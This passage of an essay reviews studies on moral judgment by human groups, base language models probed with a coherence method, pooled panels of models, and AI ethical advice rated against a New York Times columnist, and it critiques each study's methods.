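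In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups privately rated 16 such decisions from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then discussed eight of them for three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each. Afterwards, everyone privately rated all 16 again. The groups were more approving than their members had been beforehand. But the members' final private ratings were no different from their first, so they had apparently agreed to judgments they didn't personally hold.

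The second experiment, run online with 70 people, had less clear results. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in groups and 4.01 in private afterwards, so more than half of the increase remained. Neither the change in private ratings nor the difference between the group ratings and the later private ones was statistically significant, so discussion may have changed some people's minds.

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule. Participants reported less stress after the group discussion than before it, but they reported even less after the second private round. If low stress were the cause, approval ratings should have been highest in that round. The researchers attribute the low stress in that round to a carry-over from the discussion. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a computational model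 to separate several possible causes, and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals but no less sensitive to moral norms. That fits better with people drawing one another's attention to the consequences than with a group making it easier to ignore the rules.

Private opinions did change in the study by Navajas and colleagues, at least in groups that reached agreement. People at one extreme moved towards the view of the person at the other extreme. Groups in that study were free to disagree, but the German groups had to produce a joint rating, which may be why some of their members went along without being persuaded.

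Neither study can show that groups judge better. A utilitarian would call the German groups' shift an improvement, while someone who thinks a journalist must never conceal a murder would call it a decline. Committee reports, company policies and joint statements record what groups agreed to say. The results suggest, though this is conjecture, that a model trained on such texts may learn judgments that few of the signatories would give in private.

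### Finding moral judgments in base models

The hopeful argument also predicts that base models already contain good moral judgment, before anyone trains them to give it. Alizadeh and colleagues looked for it in four open base models with Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that labels moral claims as true or false without using any human answers:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims.
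2. It picks a claim and proposes a label for it.
3. It scores the whole set of labels by how well the base model can predict each one from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions.
4. It keeps the new label if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't stop at a poor solution.

The researchers compared the results with human labels from the Norm Bank and ETHICS. On the Norm Bank, the method reached at least 81% accuracy with every model and did better than the models' post-trained versions. Further training on the model's own labels worked about as well as training on human labels. The table shows accuracy on two parts of ETHICS.

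| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | Llama 3.1 8B, with the method | Mistral 7B, asked directly | Mistral 7B, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 65% | 86% | 67% | 96% |
| Which of two outcomes is more pleasant | 52% | 60% | 49% | 60% |

Base models evidently know much more about people's moral judgments than their direct answers show. This is evidence that they have learned the crowd's judgments, not that they have improved on them. The correct answers in these tests are human judgments, and ETHICS excludes items on which people disagreed, so a model that judged better than the crowd would lose points wherever it disagreed with the crowd. Some of the models may also have seen the test items during training, since both collections use public Reddit posts and other published material.

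Coherence can't close the gap either. Alizadeh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a method that looks only for consistent labels can pick up an irrelevant feature that happens to be consistent. Requiring labels to predict one another is meant to prevent this. But labels based on what most people in a society would say should easily pass both tests, even if that society's shared morality is terrible.

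A test about human rights comes closer to separating people's ideals from their conduct. It combines 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities into 8,094 pairs. Each pair appears in two statements, one about how the world is ("women have the right to equal pay") and one about how it ought to be ("women should have the right to equal pay"). The researchers counted any rejection of a statement as an error. The error rate was 12% for base models, 10% for post-trained models and 4% with the coherence method.

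All the models made far fewer errors when the statement contained "should". Alizadeh and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. That seems right, but some of the "errors" about the present world may be accurate, because many people don't have the rights they ought to have. The models seem to have learned both how people treat one another and how people think they should, and the question's wording affects which of the two their answers reflect.

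### Pooling several models

Researchers can pool the moral judgments of models instead of people. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit. Eight models scored how acceptable the conduct in each dilemma was, from 0 to 1, under each of five moral theories. A statistical procedure then used all the scores to estimate the probability that the conduct was acceptable, giving more weight to reliable models. It re-estimated each model's reliability from how well its scores fit those probabilities, and repeated the two steps.

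Reliability here means agreement with the other models. Yuan and colleagues say that they aim for coherence rather than correctness because social dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer. They use the result as a reference point for finding models that may have misunderstood a moral theory.

The procedure can still be much too confident because it multiplies the models' probabilities together, which treats their errors as independent. Suppose five models each label an act acceptable, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If the models are effectively copies of one another, the probability is still 80%. Four of the eight models in the study belong to Meta's Llama family and two come from OpenAI, so they probably share some errors. A lone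 model that correctly disagreed with the others would also get a low reliability score.

Other evidence suggests that adding models helps little. When ten models gave advice on the most divisive requests, more than 83% typically took the same side. If models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, ten of them would count as fewer than two independent judges. On the Moral Dilemma Dataset, pooling ten models got only slightly closer to human opinion than using the best single model.

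Another problem is that models can change their moral judgments when they talk to each other. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had groups of models discuss moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflect privately. Like the German groups, they became more willing to approve of breaking a moral rule for a greater good. A panel of models can therefore reach a verdict its members wouldn't have given separately, and whether that verdict is better depends on the moral theory used to judge it.

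### Advice that readers prefer

In several studies, researchers have asked people directly whether a model gives better moral judgments than humans do. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults compared explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than the human ones. But the human writers were undergraduates, who don't set a demanding standard.

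Dillion, Mondal and colleagues set a harder test in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. Scientific American reported that the preprint made a stronger claim, that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published paper's title refers only to perceived expertise, which is all that ratings can establish.

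Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of those 50 columns may have been in GPT-4o's training text. They used 20 columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example to reduce the effect of differences in style. People found Appiah's advice and the model's about equally useful when they rated single pieces of advice, but chose the model's 57% of the time when they saw both. Members of the public showed the clearest preference, choosing the model's advice 59.6% of the time. Experts in ethics, including academics and clergy, chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is compatible with a preference in either direction.

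In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues varied what 642 people knew when choosing between advice from a human expert and advice from ChatGPT. When people hadn't seen the advice, 72.6% of choices favored the human expert. When they read both pieces of advice with the sources named, 53.2% did, and with the sources hidden, 46.3% did. The advice was the same in the last two cases, so the source labels alone seem to have changed some people's opinion of it.

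Writing style may also affect the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the models' higher ratings to their language. Giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing reduces this effect but probably doesn't remove it, because a model can copy a columnist's tone and still sound more patient or thorough.

The readers who rate the advice are also a crowd, and their ratings are good evidence of wise advice only if their own moral judgment is good. They are likely to share blind spots with the people whose writing trained the model. Readers in a slaveholding society might have given high marks to thoughtful advice on how to be a kind master. A larger panel would make the average rating more precise but would not correct for shared blind spots.

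Some tests don't depend on the readers' moral views. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study which found that models had a yes–no bias that people lacked. The models' advice could change when a question was reworded so that "no" meant what "yes" had meant before. If a model contradicts itself on the same question, at least one of its answers must be wrong, whatever the right moral theory is. The models also preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that advice is not necessarily sounder because people rate it highly.

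Such tests can expose a model's bad judgment but can't show that its judgment is good, since a model may be consistently wrong. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence and found that 52 scored verdicts against a reference standard, while only 10 assessed whether a verdict was within the range reasonable people could accept. They recommend testing the quality of a model's reasoning, and whether it can notice what matters morally among many ordinary details. Researchers could also find people who acted on a model's advice and people who acted on a columnist's, and ask them a year later, along with the friends and relatives their decisions affected, whether the advice had been good.
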